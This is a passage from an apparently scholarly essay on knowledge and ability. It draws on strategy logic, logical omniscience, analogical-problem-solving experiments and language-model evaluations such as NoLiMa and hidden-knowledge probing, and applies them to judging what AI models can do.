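Moore instead holds that an agent can achieve a result by an action if he knows both that the action would achieve it and what the action is. To know what the action is, he has to know how to perform actions of that type in general and which particular things are involved in this case. A description of those things is not enough, because someone may know that dialling "the combination of the safe" would open it without knowing which number that is.

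Maisy fails one requirement or the other, depending on how the action is described. If it is described as "dial the combination", she knows that it would work but not which action it is. If it is described as "dial 448-961-5237", she knows which action it is but not that it would work.

Moore developed a logic, first presented in 1977, to let a computer draw three conclusions about a man called John and a safe. If John is at the safe and knows the combination, he can dial it and open the safe. If he tries a number, he will find out whether it is the combination. If he does not know the combination but has it written on a piece of paper, he can open the safe by reading the paper and then dialling.

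The conclusion about the paper assumes that John connects it with the safe. In Moore's litmus paper example, someone who sees the litmus paper turn red in a solution learns that the solution is acid only if he knows how the colour depends on the acidity. By the same standard, John has to know that the number on his paper is the combination of this safe. But in Moore's logic, if John knows this and has read the number, he cannot fail to put the two facts together, so he knows the combination.

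### Strategies that depend only on what the agent can tell apart

Logicians have since developed formal languages for stating what the agents in a system can bring about. A typical model consists of the states the system could be in, the actions available in each state, and a relation ~ that links the states an agent cannot tell apart. A strategy σ assigns an action to every state. *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (Knight and Maubert, 2019) explains that a strategy is uniform if it prescribes the same choice in all situations that the agent cannot tell apart. In symbols, σ(q) = σ(q′) whenever q ~ q′. An agent following a non-uniform strategy would be reacting to differences she could not detect.

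An agent can sometimes succeed with a uniform strategy without knowing everything. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski, 2017) gives the example of a man who wants to force someone to vote for a certain candidate. He cannot see the vote, but he can punish the voter unless she hands him proof that she voted as instructed. This ensures that she either obeys or is punished, even though he does not learn how she voted if she refuses to show proof.

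There are then three conditions that someone might have in mind when saying that an agent can achieve a goal from the actual state q:

- **Full information:** some strategy, uniform or not, succeeds from q.
- **Objective ability:** some uniform strategy succeeds from q.
- **Subjective ability:** a single uniform strategy succeeds from every state that the agent cannot tell apart from q.

A strategy succeeds from a state only if it achieves the goal however events turn out from there. Jamroga and colleagues interpret the full-information condition as describing what an agent might achieve "if allowed to make lucky guesses along the way". An agent with subjective ability doesn't need lucky guesses, because she can identify a strategy that she knows will work.

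Suppose Maisy knows that the code of a safe is either 17 or 42, and that a wrong code will jam the lock permanently. The code is in fact 17. With full information she could follow the strategy "dial 17 if the code is 17, and 42 if it is 42", which always succeeds but is not uniform, because she cannot tell the two states apart. The strategy "dial 17" is uniform and succeeds from the actual state, so she has the objective ability to open the safe. She lacks the subjective ability because "dial 17" fails if the code is 42 and "dial 42" fails if it is 17, so no uniform strategy succeeds from both states.

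In this example, objective ability requires nothing beyond the full-information condition, because Maisy acts only once and any single action that works in the actual state belongs to some uniform strategy. The two conditions would differ if the lock set its code at random after she pressed a start button. A strategy with full information could enter whichever code the lock set, but a uniform strategy must use the same number for both codes, so it cannot be certain to succeed.

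| | The code is already 17 | The lock chooses 17 or 42 after she presses start |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | Can open it | Can open it |
| Objective ability | Can open it | Cannot open it |
| Subjective ability | Cannot open it | Cannot open it |

Computing what an agent could achieve with full information is also much easier. A program can choose the best action for each state separately, whereas a uniform strategy must use the same action in all states the agent cannot tell apart. Jamroga and colleagues therefore suggest using the easier calculation as an upper bound, since if no strategy succeeds with full information, no uniform strategy does either. Runs with hints can give evaluators a similar rough bound. If an agent fails even after someone points out the right file, it is unlikely to succeed without that help, unless the hint confused it.

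Maisy does know one thing about the safe whose code is already set, which is that some number will open it. Logicians call this de dicto knowledge of a winning strategy. Knowing of a particular strategy that it will win is de re knowledge. Belardinelli (2014), in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies*, illustrates the difference with a game in which player A secretly chooses 0 or 1, then B chooses 0 or 1, and B wins if the two numbers differ. If K stands for "B knows that", ∃y for "there is a strategy y for B such that", and W for "B wins", then

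K ∃y W is true, but ∃y K W is false.

B knows that there is a winning move, because 1 beats 0 and 0 beats 1, but she does not know which move it is. Belardinelli points out that de dicto knowledge (knowing that a winning strategy exists) does not guarantee that an agent can carry out the strategy. For a uniform strategy, de re knowledge (knowing which strategy wins) amounts to subjective ability.

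If Maisy cannot rule out that the lock is broken, she lacks even the de dicto knowledge that some number will open the safe, although dialling 17 would still open it.

Objective ability is close to what Schwarz calls the effective reading of "can", and subjective ability is close to the transparent reading. But suppose Dotty wrongly believes that a door is locked. On the transparent reading, she can open it. In a logical model, she lacks the subjective ability to open it, because opening the door fails in the states where it is locked. The model would match Schwarz's result only if it ignored the states in which no strategy succeeds.

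### A note with the code on it

Now suppose Maisy has read a note with the number 17 on it, and 17 is the code. Whether she can open the safe depends on which states the modeller includes.

In a model with two states, the code and the number on the note are either both 17 or both 42. Maisy can tell these states apart because she has read the note. The strategy "dial the number on the note" is therefore uniform, and it succeeds in both states, so in this model she has the subjective ability to open the safe. But the real Maisy may have taken the 17 for a bus route and have no idea what to dial.

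The modeller can represent this by adding two states in which the note and the code disagree. After Maisy reads 17, the code could be either 17 or 42 as far as she knows. No number opens the safe in both cases, so in this model she lacks the subjective ability, although she has read the same note and the code is still 17. To decide which states to include, the modeller must already know whether she takes the number to be the code. The model can therefore record whether she recognised the information, but it cannot predict it.

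Some cases fit neither model. Suppose a colleague told Maisy yesterday that the code was on the yellow note in the desk. This morning she read the note while looking for a pen, but now, at the safe, she does not think of it. The four-state model is wrong because she knows that the note and the code agree, and would confirm it if asked. The two-state model is correct about what she has learned, but it implies that she can open the safe.

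The difficulty comes from how these logics define knowledge. An agent knows whatever is true in every state she cannot rule out. Anything that follows from what she knows is also true in all those states, so she knows every logical consequence of what she knows, and every logical truth, however long the proof. This property is called logical omniscience. A logically omniscient reader of the twenty letters about the safe would know the combination as soon as she read the two that matter, because it is 448-961-5237 in every state compatible with both.

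This idealisation can be useful. An engineer checking whether a voting system reveals too much information should probably assume that a coercer will draw every possible conclusion from what he sees. But someone who uses such a logic to judge what an agent can do assumes that the agent recognises everything its information implies.

### Information that is available for some purposes and not for others

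*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) gives an example of the strange consequences of logical omniscience. Professor Moriarty threatens to explode a bomb unless John Watson correctly answers a difficult logic problem by noon. A few seconds before noon, Watson learns that Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within easy reach. Looking at the note is obviously reasonable. But standard decision theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including the answer, so on this theory Watson is already certain of it and would gain nothing from the small effort of looking.

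One might try to require only that people accept obvious implications. Elga and Rayo show why this does not work if a person has a single set of degrees of belief. Let q(A) be Watson's confidence in a sentence A, and let A₁ obviously imply A₂, A₂ obviously imply A₃, and so on up to Aₙ. If he accepts every obvious step, then

q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ).

It follows that q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ), so he also accepts the implication from A₁ to Aₙ, even if mathematicians would need hours to discover it. Anyone who accepts all the obvious implications therefore accepts many that are not obvious.

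Elga and Rayo's solution is to give up the single set of degrees of belief. They describe two people trying to fill in the four blanks in "_ _ _ _ M T". Both know the word "dreamt", can spell it, and would use it correctly in an essay, but only one of them manages to fill in the blanks. According to Elga and Rayo, both possess the information, but only one has access to it for the purpose of solving the puzzle. They represent a person by an access table, which lists the conditions under which she might have to choose and, for each condition, the probabilities that guide her choice. The rational action under each condition is the one with the best expected result by that row's probabilities.

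*Fragmentation and information access* (2019) gives further examples of information that is easier to access for one purpose than another. When asked how he knows his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, Jack immediately answers that she lives in apartment 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he cannot come up with her name. A patient with brain damage could not report the angle of a slot or turn a card to match it, but she turned the card correctly when asked to put it into the slot. In the early 1980s, hackers prized telephone directories sorted by number, which let them look up who had a given number. The ordinary directory had the same entries, but they would have had to search hundreds of pages to find a number.

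An access table for the language model that reads the twenty letters might look like this:

| Condition | Relevant information available |
|---|---|
| The user asks for the combination of the safe | None |
| The user asks what the owner uses for everything he locks | It is his childhood telephone number |
| The user asks for the owner's childhood telephone number | It is 448-961-5237 |
| The user asks for the combination and adds that the letters contain everything necessary | The combination is 448-961-5237 |

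The hint in the last row makes both facts available to the model for answering the question, without stating either of them. The table therefore shows both senses of "can". The model can state the combination in the last condition but not in the first, and there is no need to decide whether it "really" knows the combination.

Thinking can have the same effect as a hint. Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence about the weather is true:

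((S & ¬W) ∨ S) & (¬(W & S) & ((S & W) ∨ W))

Here S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy. At first glance, Watson thinks the sentence might well be true. Then he considers it piece by piece. The part before the middle "&" is true only if it is sunny, and the part after it only if it is windy and not sunny. The sentence is therefore a contradiction, and he declines the bet. In Elga and Rayo's model, each piece he attends to makes more logical information available to him, which he keeps for the next step. At each step he can also choose whether the likely benefit of continuing justifies the effort. An evaluator who gives an AI model no room to reason before it answers may therefore be testing only what it recognises at first glance.

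Elga and Rayo want the conditions in an access table to be fine enough to capture the agent's behaviour and coarse enough to describe it systematically, but they offer no exact rule for this. If every possible wording of a question gets its own row, the table only lists what the agent did in each case and explains nothing. The tables also do not identify the mechanism that makes information available. Elga and Rayo see this as an advantage, because it lets one compare agents that are built quite differently. On their account, a person believes something if her table as a whole predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with the belief, not merely if it appears in some row.

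Even the weaker logical competence that Elga and Rayo require is sometimes too demanding. Suppose someone draws a card from a full pack and correctly puts the chance of an ace at 4/52, of a heart at 13/52, and of the ace of hearts at 1/52. In the simple version of their model, if she has aces and hearts in mind, she must put the chance of an ace or a heart at exactly 16/52. Elga and Rayo concede that people would often not call her irrational if she did not.

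Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, agrees that the problem is often one of access. When he makes a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two moves, someone could explain the mistake without telling him anything new, since he already knew where each piece could go. But he thinks dividing the mind into fragments is still too crude. A person can typically combine two or three relevant facts but not seven or eight, and the models he knows do not account for this. Information may also be badly indexed, or stored in a form that is hard to convert into the one a task needs. Schwarz doubts that any simple, general description covers all the ways access can fail. If there is none, we can fill in the access table of a person or an AI system only by testing it under many different conditions.

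## Solvers who have read the solution and do not see that it applies

Psychologists have long run experiments in which everyone has read the solution to a problem, but only some participants learn that it is relevant. The best-known of these use the radiation problem, which Karl Duncker devised. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue on the way to it, while weak rays would affect neither. The doctor has to destroy the tumour and spare the tissue. One solution is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that their effects add up only where they meet.

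### The general and the fortress

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a military story with the same solution. A general wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to it, but all are laid with mines that explode if a large force passes. The general therefore divides his army into small groups, which march down different roads and reach the fortress at the same time.

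In one experiment, students memorised three stories, including this one, for what looked like a memory test. After a short break, they worked on the radiation problem. For some, the instructions added that "one of the stories you read before will give you a hint". The table compares these students with students from another experiment who had read no story.

| What the students had | Students who proposed converging rays |
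|---|---|
| No story | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| The general's story, without the hint | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| The general's story and the hint | 11 of 12 (92%) |

Even the 20 per cent may be too high. Two of the three successful students in that group gave incomplete solutions and said they had not considered using the stories. Forgetting does not explain the failures, because students without the hint recalled about 34 of the story's 43 statements, and students with the hint recalled about 32. In Schwarz's terms, most of the students could solve the problem in the effective sense once they had memorised the story, but few could in the transparent sense.

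An experimenter needs all three conditions to tell missing information from unrecognised information. Without the hinted group, the small rise from 8 to 20 per cent would suggest that the story was of little use or that the students had not understood it. Without the group that read no story, we could suppose that students generally know the solution and only need encouragement. Without the group that read the story but got no hint, we would learn that the story and the hint help together, but not that most people who know the story fail to use it. With all three, we can attribute about 12 percentage points to having the information and another 72 to being told that it is relevant.

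The groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the hint also helped in another of the experiments, in which 37 students read only the general's story. Two solved the problem before reading the story, 14 solved it after reading the story but before receiving the hint, and 12 more solved it after the hint. Bauernschmidt later repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that students with the hint did significantly better.

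The other nine of the 37 failed even with the hint. They had the information and knew that it was relevant, so failing to recognise its relevance cannot fully explain the result. Novick and Holyoak (1991) describe comparing hinted and unhinted groups as a way to study retrieval, the step in which a person recalls an earlier problem. The person must then work out which parts of the two problems correspond and adapt the old solution to the new one. The nine students may have failed at either of these later steps.

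### Clues that almost give the answer away

Students may have missed the connection because a fortress has little in common with a tumour. Perfetto, Bransford and Franks (1983) used much more obvious clues. In one riddle, participants had to explain how a man could have married twenty women from his town, although all of them were still alive and he had never divorced. They had already read that a minister marries several people each week. Participants who knew that the sentences they had read were relevant solved a high percentage of the riddles, but those who did not know solved no more than people who had not read the sentences.

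Adams, Kasserman and colleagues (1988), in *Memory access*, found that this failure depends partly on how people first meet the information. Participants more often used the clues without being told to if they had read them as small problems, which took similar thinking to solving the riddle, than if they had read them as plain facts.

Solvers also do better when they have seen the principle more than once. In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) found that summarising a single story, being told its underlying principle, or being given a diagram of that principle did little to help participants. But people who read two stories with the same solution and described what they had in common often worked out the general principle, and those who understood it better were more likely to solve the new problem. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that people with a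 better grasp of the principle were more successful both before and after the hint. Recognising a solution and applying it therefore partly depend on the same understanding, so an evaluator should not assume that a hint affects only recognition.

In most of these experiments, people read the information before they saw the problem, whereas an AI agent is usually given its task before it opens the file that would help. Evidence is mixed on whether this second order makes recognition easier. Gick and Holyoak (1980) also tested students who had worked on the radiation problem for ten minutes before reading the general's story. Without a hint, 35 per cent of them solved the problem just after reading the story, compared with 41 per cent of those who read the story first. However, Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people given cues to puzzles they had already failed to solve used the cues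 without being told to. A success rate measured with one order may therefore not hold for the other.

### Relevant material in a model's prompt

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended this line of research to language models. They reported that GPT-3, an early large model, could solve many kinds of analogy problem without worked examples. Critics suspected that the problems resembled text from its training, so they tested models on puzzles with a rearranged alphabet. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) defends the original claim with results on such puzzles.

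The dispute is about whether models can reason by analogy at all. In a typical letter puzzle, the model sees how one string changes and has to make the same change to another. Like a student who has received the hint, it does not have to discover that the first string is relevant.

Tests with long prompts come closer to the unhinted condition. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the evaluator hides a relevant sentence, the needle, in a long irrelevant text and asks a question about it. The task is often easy because the question and the needle share words. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this overlap. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" The model has to connect the opera house with the city to see that the sentence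 is relevant. Some questions require a further step, for example by asking about Saxony, the German state that contains Dresden.

Scores fell steeply as the text grew longer. GPT-4o, one of the best models in the original test, scored 99.3 per cent on short texts and 69.7 per cent on texts of 32,000 tokens. Most of the other models fell to less than half their short-text scores. Letting a model reason in writing before answering helped, but did not prevent the decline.

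Comparing short and long texts partly tests whether the three conditions hold. If a model answers correctly when the text is short, its background knowledge must include the opera house's location, and it must be able to draw the conclusion. When it fails with a longer text, that knowledge has not changed and the needle is still in the prompt. This suggests that the model did not recognise the needle as relevant.

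The length of the prompt is another possible explanation. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) argues that longer prompts make models perform worse even when they find the relevant information without error. If so, a model might pick out the sentence about Yuki and still fail to draw the conclusion because the surrounding text is so long.

Two further tests by Modarressi and colleagues suggest that finding the needle is nevertheless a large part of the difficulty. In the first, the question repeated the needle's own words, as in "Which character lives next to the Semper Opera House?", and longer texts lowered scores only slightly. This shows that the model can find and read the sentence in a long text, but the question no longer requires the inference. The second test kept the inference and offered a list of names that included the right one. On the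 harder questions, with 32,000 tokens of text, the list raised a Llama model's score from 25.9 to 87.2 per cent. Guessing cannot explain this rise, because even with only two names to choose from, a model that knew 25.9 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 63 per cent. The names probably helped by giving the model words to look for in the text.

More recent results show the same decline in small models. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7 per cent on NoLiMa with 4,000 tokens and 17.2 per cent with 32,000. Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6 to 4.0 per cent. The paper's method, which uses the question to adjust how the model represents the positions of words, raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores to 56.5 and 29.1 per cent. The gain suggests the unmodified model failed some questions it had the means to answer.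 We can infer little from these figures about the strongest models of 2026, which are far larger.

### What a hint adds besides pointing

A hint can narrow the task or do part of it for the model, as in the example of the letters about the safe. The same problem arises when evaluators show a model which part of a program contains a security flaw.

Gick and Holyoak's hint did narrow the task. The students could check each of the three stories for a solution, which, as Gick and Holyoak pointed out in 1980, would be impractical in ordinary life, where almost any memory might be relevant. But there is good evidence that the hint did not contain the solution. In the experiment with 37 students, a further group of ten read an irrelevant story about twins instead of the general's. One solved the problem before reading the story. The other nine received the same hint and none succeeded, whereas the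 hint helped 12 of the 21 students who had read the general's story and not yet solved the problem. Nine people are too few to rule out a small effect, since a hint that helped one person in four would still fail with all nine about 8 per cent of the time.

Another check is to keep the hint and change the story it points to. In an earlier experiment, some students read that the general used an unguarded supply road, while others read that he dug a tunnel. All the students were told that the story might help. Those who had read about the supply road tended to suggest sending the rays down the oesophagus, and those who had read about the tunnel tended to suggest an operation. Their answers depended on the story, as they should if the hint only directed them to it. Harding and Sharadin look for this kind of dependence when they ask whether a model is trying to do a task.

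The same checks work for prompts. Li, Krishnan and Padman's neutral sentence, which was about as long as their hint, served the same purpose as the irrelevant story. Suppose an evaluator adds one of the following sentences to the long text that contains the needle about Yuki.

| Added sentence | What it gives the model |
|---|---|
| "The text has several chapters." | Extra words, but no help |
| "One sentence in the text answers the question." | Assurance that the answer is there |
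| "The answer is in a sentence about someone's home." | A narrower search |
| "The Semper Opera House is in Dresden." | The missing inference and words to search for |
| "Read the sentence about Yuki again." | The right sentence and, in effect, the answer |

To find out whether a hint gives away the answer, the evaluator can run it with and without the needle in the text. Let s be the success rate with the needle and t the success rate without it. The gain that depends on the needle is then

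(s with hint − s without hint) − (t with hint − t without hint).

If the hint "Read the sentence about Yuki again" raises the score as much without the needle as with it, the model is only copying the name from the hint.

This calculation does not detect when a hint supplies the inference. If the needle is missing, a model that learns the opera house is in Dresden still does not know who lives next to it, so t stays low and the whole gain seems to come from pointing. The evaluator can check separately whether the model knows where the opera house is, but a model may know this and still not think of it while reading about Yuki.

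*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) uses a version of NoLiMa with a second needle, which agrees with general knowledge in one setting and contradicts it in another. The model also has to cite the sentences that support its answer. If the text placed the opera house in Lyon and the model still answered a question about Dresden with "Yuki", it would be relying on what it had learned in training. The citations help distinguish a model that found the right sentence from one that guessed the right name. However, asking for citations is a weak hint that the text contains the answer.

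Marking the needle more cleanly separates help with finding it from help with the inference, because a mark shows the model where to look without stating any new fact. The paper on the Qwen models includes a condition in which the researchers mark the evidence by hand. If a mark restores most of the lost score, the model could draw the inference once it was directed to the right sentence. If the model succeeds only when it is also told that the opera house is in Dresden, it needed more than the needle's location.

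Even a bare mark greatly narrows the search. At about 20 tokens per sentence, a text of 32,000 tokens has some 1,600 sentences, so marking one of them conveys almost 11 bits, slightly more than naming the right file in the archive example. An evaluator could therefore mark 16 sentences, including the needle, so that the model still has to pick it out, but from a much smaller set. If the model did nearly as well as with a single mark, we could conclude that it recognises the needle among a few candidates and fails mainly because it does not consider the right sentence when the text is unmarked. If its score fell sharply, it had been relying on the single mark to identify the needle.

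Marks on irrelevant sentences are a useful comparison, but they may worsen performance. Of Gick and Holyoak's students who had read no story, 28 per cent suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive. Only 2 per cent of those who had read about the general and been told that the story might help suggested this. Directing people to one idea seems to have kept them from others. Models can be distracted too. Modarressi and colleagues found that scores fell when they added an irrelevant sentence that shared words with the question. An evaluator who compares a good hint only with a misleading one will therefore overestimate the good hint's benefit. She also needs runs with a neutral sentence and with nothing added.

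All these comparisons are easy to make when the relevant information is in the prompt, because the evaluator can delete it and run the same model again. It is harder to delete a fact that the model learned in training, which makes it much harder to establish what the model would have done without it.

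## Facts a model stores but does not produce

An evaluator cannot look up what a model's weights contain, so she can only infer that the model holds a fact it does not state. She can infer this from the model's behaviour or from the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) proposed a way to measure how much a model knows, including what it does not state.

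### Knowing a fact as ranking its answers

A single reply is weak evidence of what a model knows, because the reply may change with the wording of the question or by chance. Gekhman and colleagues therefore collect many plausible answers to a question and pair each correct one with each incorrect one. A scoring method S gives every answer a number, and the model's knowledge of the fact is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher number:

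K = (pairs with S(correct) > S(incorrect)) / (all pairs)

A model with K = 1 knows the fact perfectly, while random scores would give a K of about 0.5.

External scoring uses only the model's output probabilities. One method uses the probability that the model would write the answer. Another shows the model the question with a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of a yes. Internal scoring uses the hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next. The researchers train a classifier, which takes a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict whether an answer is correct. If internal scoring gives a clearly higher K than every external method, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

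One example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", asked of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
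| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs, and K is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. When answers are scored by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" beats every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" beats none, so K is 3/8. When the model judges the answers, "Volvo Buses" beats three wrong ones and ties with "BMW Group", and "Volvo" beats two, so K is 5/8. The classifier ranks all eight pairs correctly, so K is 1. However, K measures only ranking. The classifier scores even "Volvo Buses" below 0.5, so a yes-or-no test with a cutoff of 0.5 would reject all six answers.

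### Answers that never came up in 1,000 attempts

Gekhman and colleagues tested three open-weight models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B) on about 1,700 questions, which asked whom a person is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product or which label represents a musician. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another language model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing.

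On average, K was 40 per cent higher with the classifier than with the best external method, a relative difference such as a rise from 0.5 to 0.7. The difference was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama.

For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer to these samples, the classifier ranked it above every wrong one for 9 per cent of all questions, or 7.2 per cent by a stricter count. An answer that a model had a 0.3 per cent chance of writing would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 95 per cent of the time, so in most of these cases the model's chance of writing the correct answer was probably lower than that.

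If the classifier reads the answer from the model, the model holds these facts but does not retrieve them. Holding a fact in this way is less than being able to answer the question, because someone else has to propose the right answer first. Someone with Gemma's weights, a trained classifier and a list of all bus manufacturers could score every name and pick the one with the highest score. A chatbot user cannot do this because they cannot see the hidden states, and the method is impractical for questions such as whom a stranger is married to, because nobody has a short list of candidates.

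Failing to retrieve a fact is different from retrieving it without seeing its relevance. Suppose an AI assistant has to order a gearbox for a Volvo B58 bus from the manufacturer and writes to BMW. If it also answers "BMW" when asked who makes the bus, it has failed to retrieve the fact, and telling it to think about the manufacturer would probably not help. If it answers "Volvo Buses", it can retrieve the fact but did not use it for the order, and the same reminder might be enough. A direct question therefore helps separate the two failures. The questions in *Inside-Out* were all direct, so the models did not have to notice that a fact was relevant.

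### Does the classifier read the answer or supply it?

The classifier learned from answers that the researchers had labelled as correct or incorrect. It might therefore have learned to answer the questions itself instead of reading the answers from the model.

Gekhman and colleagues trained the classifier on 2,000 questions that did not appear in the test. Labels about other products cannot teach it who makes the Volvo B58. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. Halving the number of training questions made little difference.

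The researchers trained the classifier mostly on questions the model had answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one the model had produced for the same question. Otherwise, the classifier might have learned to distinguish questions the model can answer from questions it cannot. It could still have learned to prefer answers the model is likely to write, since the correct ones were the model's first choices. But that preference would have counted against answers the model never wrote in 1,000 attempts, so it cannot explain the most striking result.

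Despite these precautions, the classifier could still be using a general rule of thumb. A classifier that favoured answers sharing a word with the question would also put "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" ahead of the other four. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that contained the full correct answer, but this question contains only part of "Volvo Buses", so it was kept. This rule might help with manufacturers, and with spouses who share a surname, but it would rarely help with authors or record labels. The classifier beat the external methods for all four types of question and all three models, so this rule alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

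In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), models wrote conclusions to logical arguments. Ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as a classifier on the models' hidden states. The models often failed by writing fragments, which can be spotted from the text alone. The short names in *Inside-Out* offer fewer clues of this kind, but a comparison with a text-only classifier would still be a useful check on its results.

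Villuri and colleagues then ran a test that left fewer such clues. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, was asked whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A classifier trained on the model's hidden states scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one in 96 per cent of comparisons. A classifier trained on the output of a general-purpose text encoder did so in only 64 per cent, so the first result did not come from training on the labels alone.

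However, most of this knowledge was not hidden in Gekhman and colleagues' sense. The difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" was higher for the valid conclusion than for the invalid one in 89 per cent of comparisons. This difference was positive for every conclusion, so the model always answered "yes". With a higher cut-off for "yes", its accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent. In models with four and eight billion parameters, the classifier ranked conclusions only about one percentage point better than the output scores did.

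A bad cut-off cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because its external methods also rank answers instead of taking the model's yes or no. The two studies may differ because checking a conclusion against given premises is a different task from recalling who married whom. Even so, an evaluator who finds that a classifier outperforms a model's replies should first check whether the model's output probabilities also outperform them.

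In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), classifiers trained on one model also detected invented names in text that other models had written. The paper concludes that the classifiers mostly capture signs of factuality that models share, rather than signs particular to one model. The classifiers need not have learned the facts from their labels, because models trained on similar text will store many of the same facts. But detecting an error in another model's text does not show whether that model stored the correct fact.

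Evaluators also cannot assume that one classifier will work for every subject. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on one task transfer poorly to others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also reports such failures, but a classifier trained on all the domains together did well on each. Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on the same four types of question, so it might miss what a model knows about other subjects, such as chemistry.

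### Letting the model remind itself

Two later studies looked for stored facts without reading hidden states. In one, *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared the same models with and without written reasoning before the answer. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and counted how often at least one was correct. Reasoning raised this figure for all three models, and in some cases nearly doubled it, although most questions were about a single fact and required no deduction. The models in *Inside-Out* had to reply with just the answer, so reasoning might have helped them produce some of the facts they failed to give in 1,000 attempts.

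Part of the benefit of reasoning came from the extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions was 26.2 per cent, up from 20.6 per cent without reasoning. The content of the reasoning also helped. The model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but got it right when it reasoned by listing the kings. The researchers then removed the statement that gave the answer and showed the model the rest of its list with reasoning switched off, and it again named the right king.

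False facts in a model's own reasoning can also lead it to a wrong answer. On the same set of questions, 41.4 per cent of answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, but only 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. Question difficulty accounts for part of this difference, but the difference also appeared between attempts at the same question.

Reasoning may also help by improving a model's guesses. Calderon and colleagues compared facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly with facts that it apparently had not stored. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the first group and at most 20 per cent of the second. If guessing or deduction were the whole explanation, we would expect a smaller difference, although a model that has stored a fact may also know more about the subject, which would help it guess or deduce the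 answer.

The results also suggest that evaluators are most likely to underestimate a model's knowledge of obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5 per cent of those from popular pages. It directly recalled only 63.3 per cent of the stored facts from rarely visited pages, compared with 84.6 per cent of those from popular ones. A test of obscure facts without reasoning may therefore greatly understate what the model knows.

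### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach one?

Evaluators face a similar problem when they fine-tune a model (train it further on a small set of examples). If the model then passes a test it used to fail, the examples may have brought out an ability it already had or given it a new one.

Fine-tuning can teach facts. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on statements about fictitious celebrities, so any information the models then had about these people must have come from the fine-tuning.

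To tell whether fine-tuning taught a model facts or brought out facts it already stored, an evaluator can test it on facts that were not in the training examples. Suppose she fine-tunes a model on the makers of 100 buses and it then does better on 100 other buses. The examples did not cover the other buses, so unless the new answers follow from some general pattern, the model must have stored them already. This argument is weaker for skills. A hundred examples of security flaws might teach the model a method that works on programs it has never seen, so success on new programs would not prove that it had the skill before.

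Villuri and colleagues' experiment suggests another test. Adding four worked examples to Qwen3-0.6B's prompt raised its accuracy from 50 to about 81 per cent, the same as when they moved the cut-off. The probability that the model scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one rose only from 0.88 to 0.89, while its average score moved almost exactly to the cut-off. The examples therefore mostly corrected the model's bias towards "yes" and taught it little about logic.

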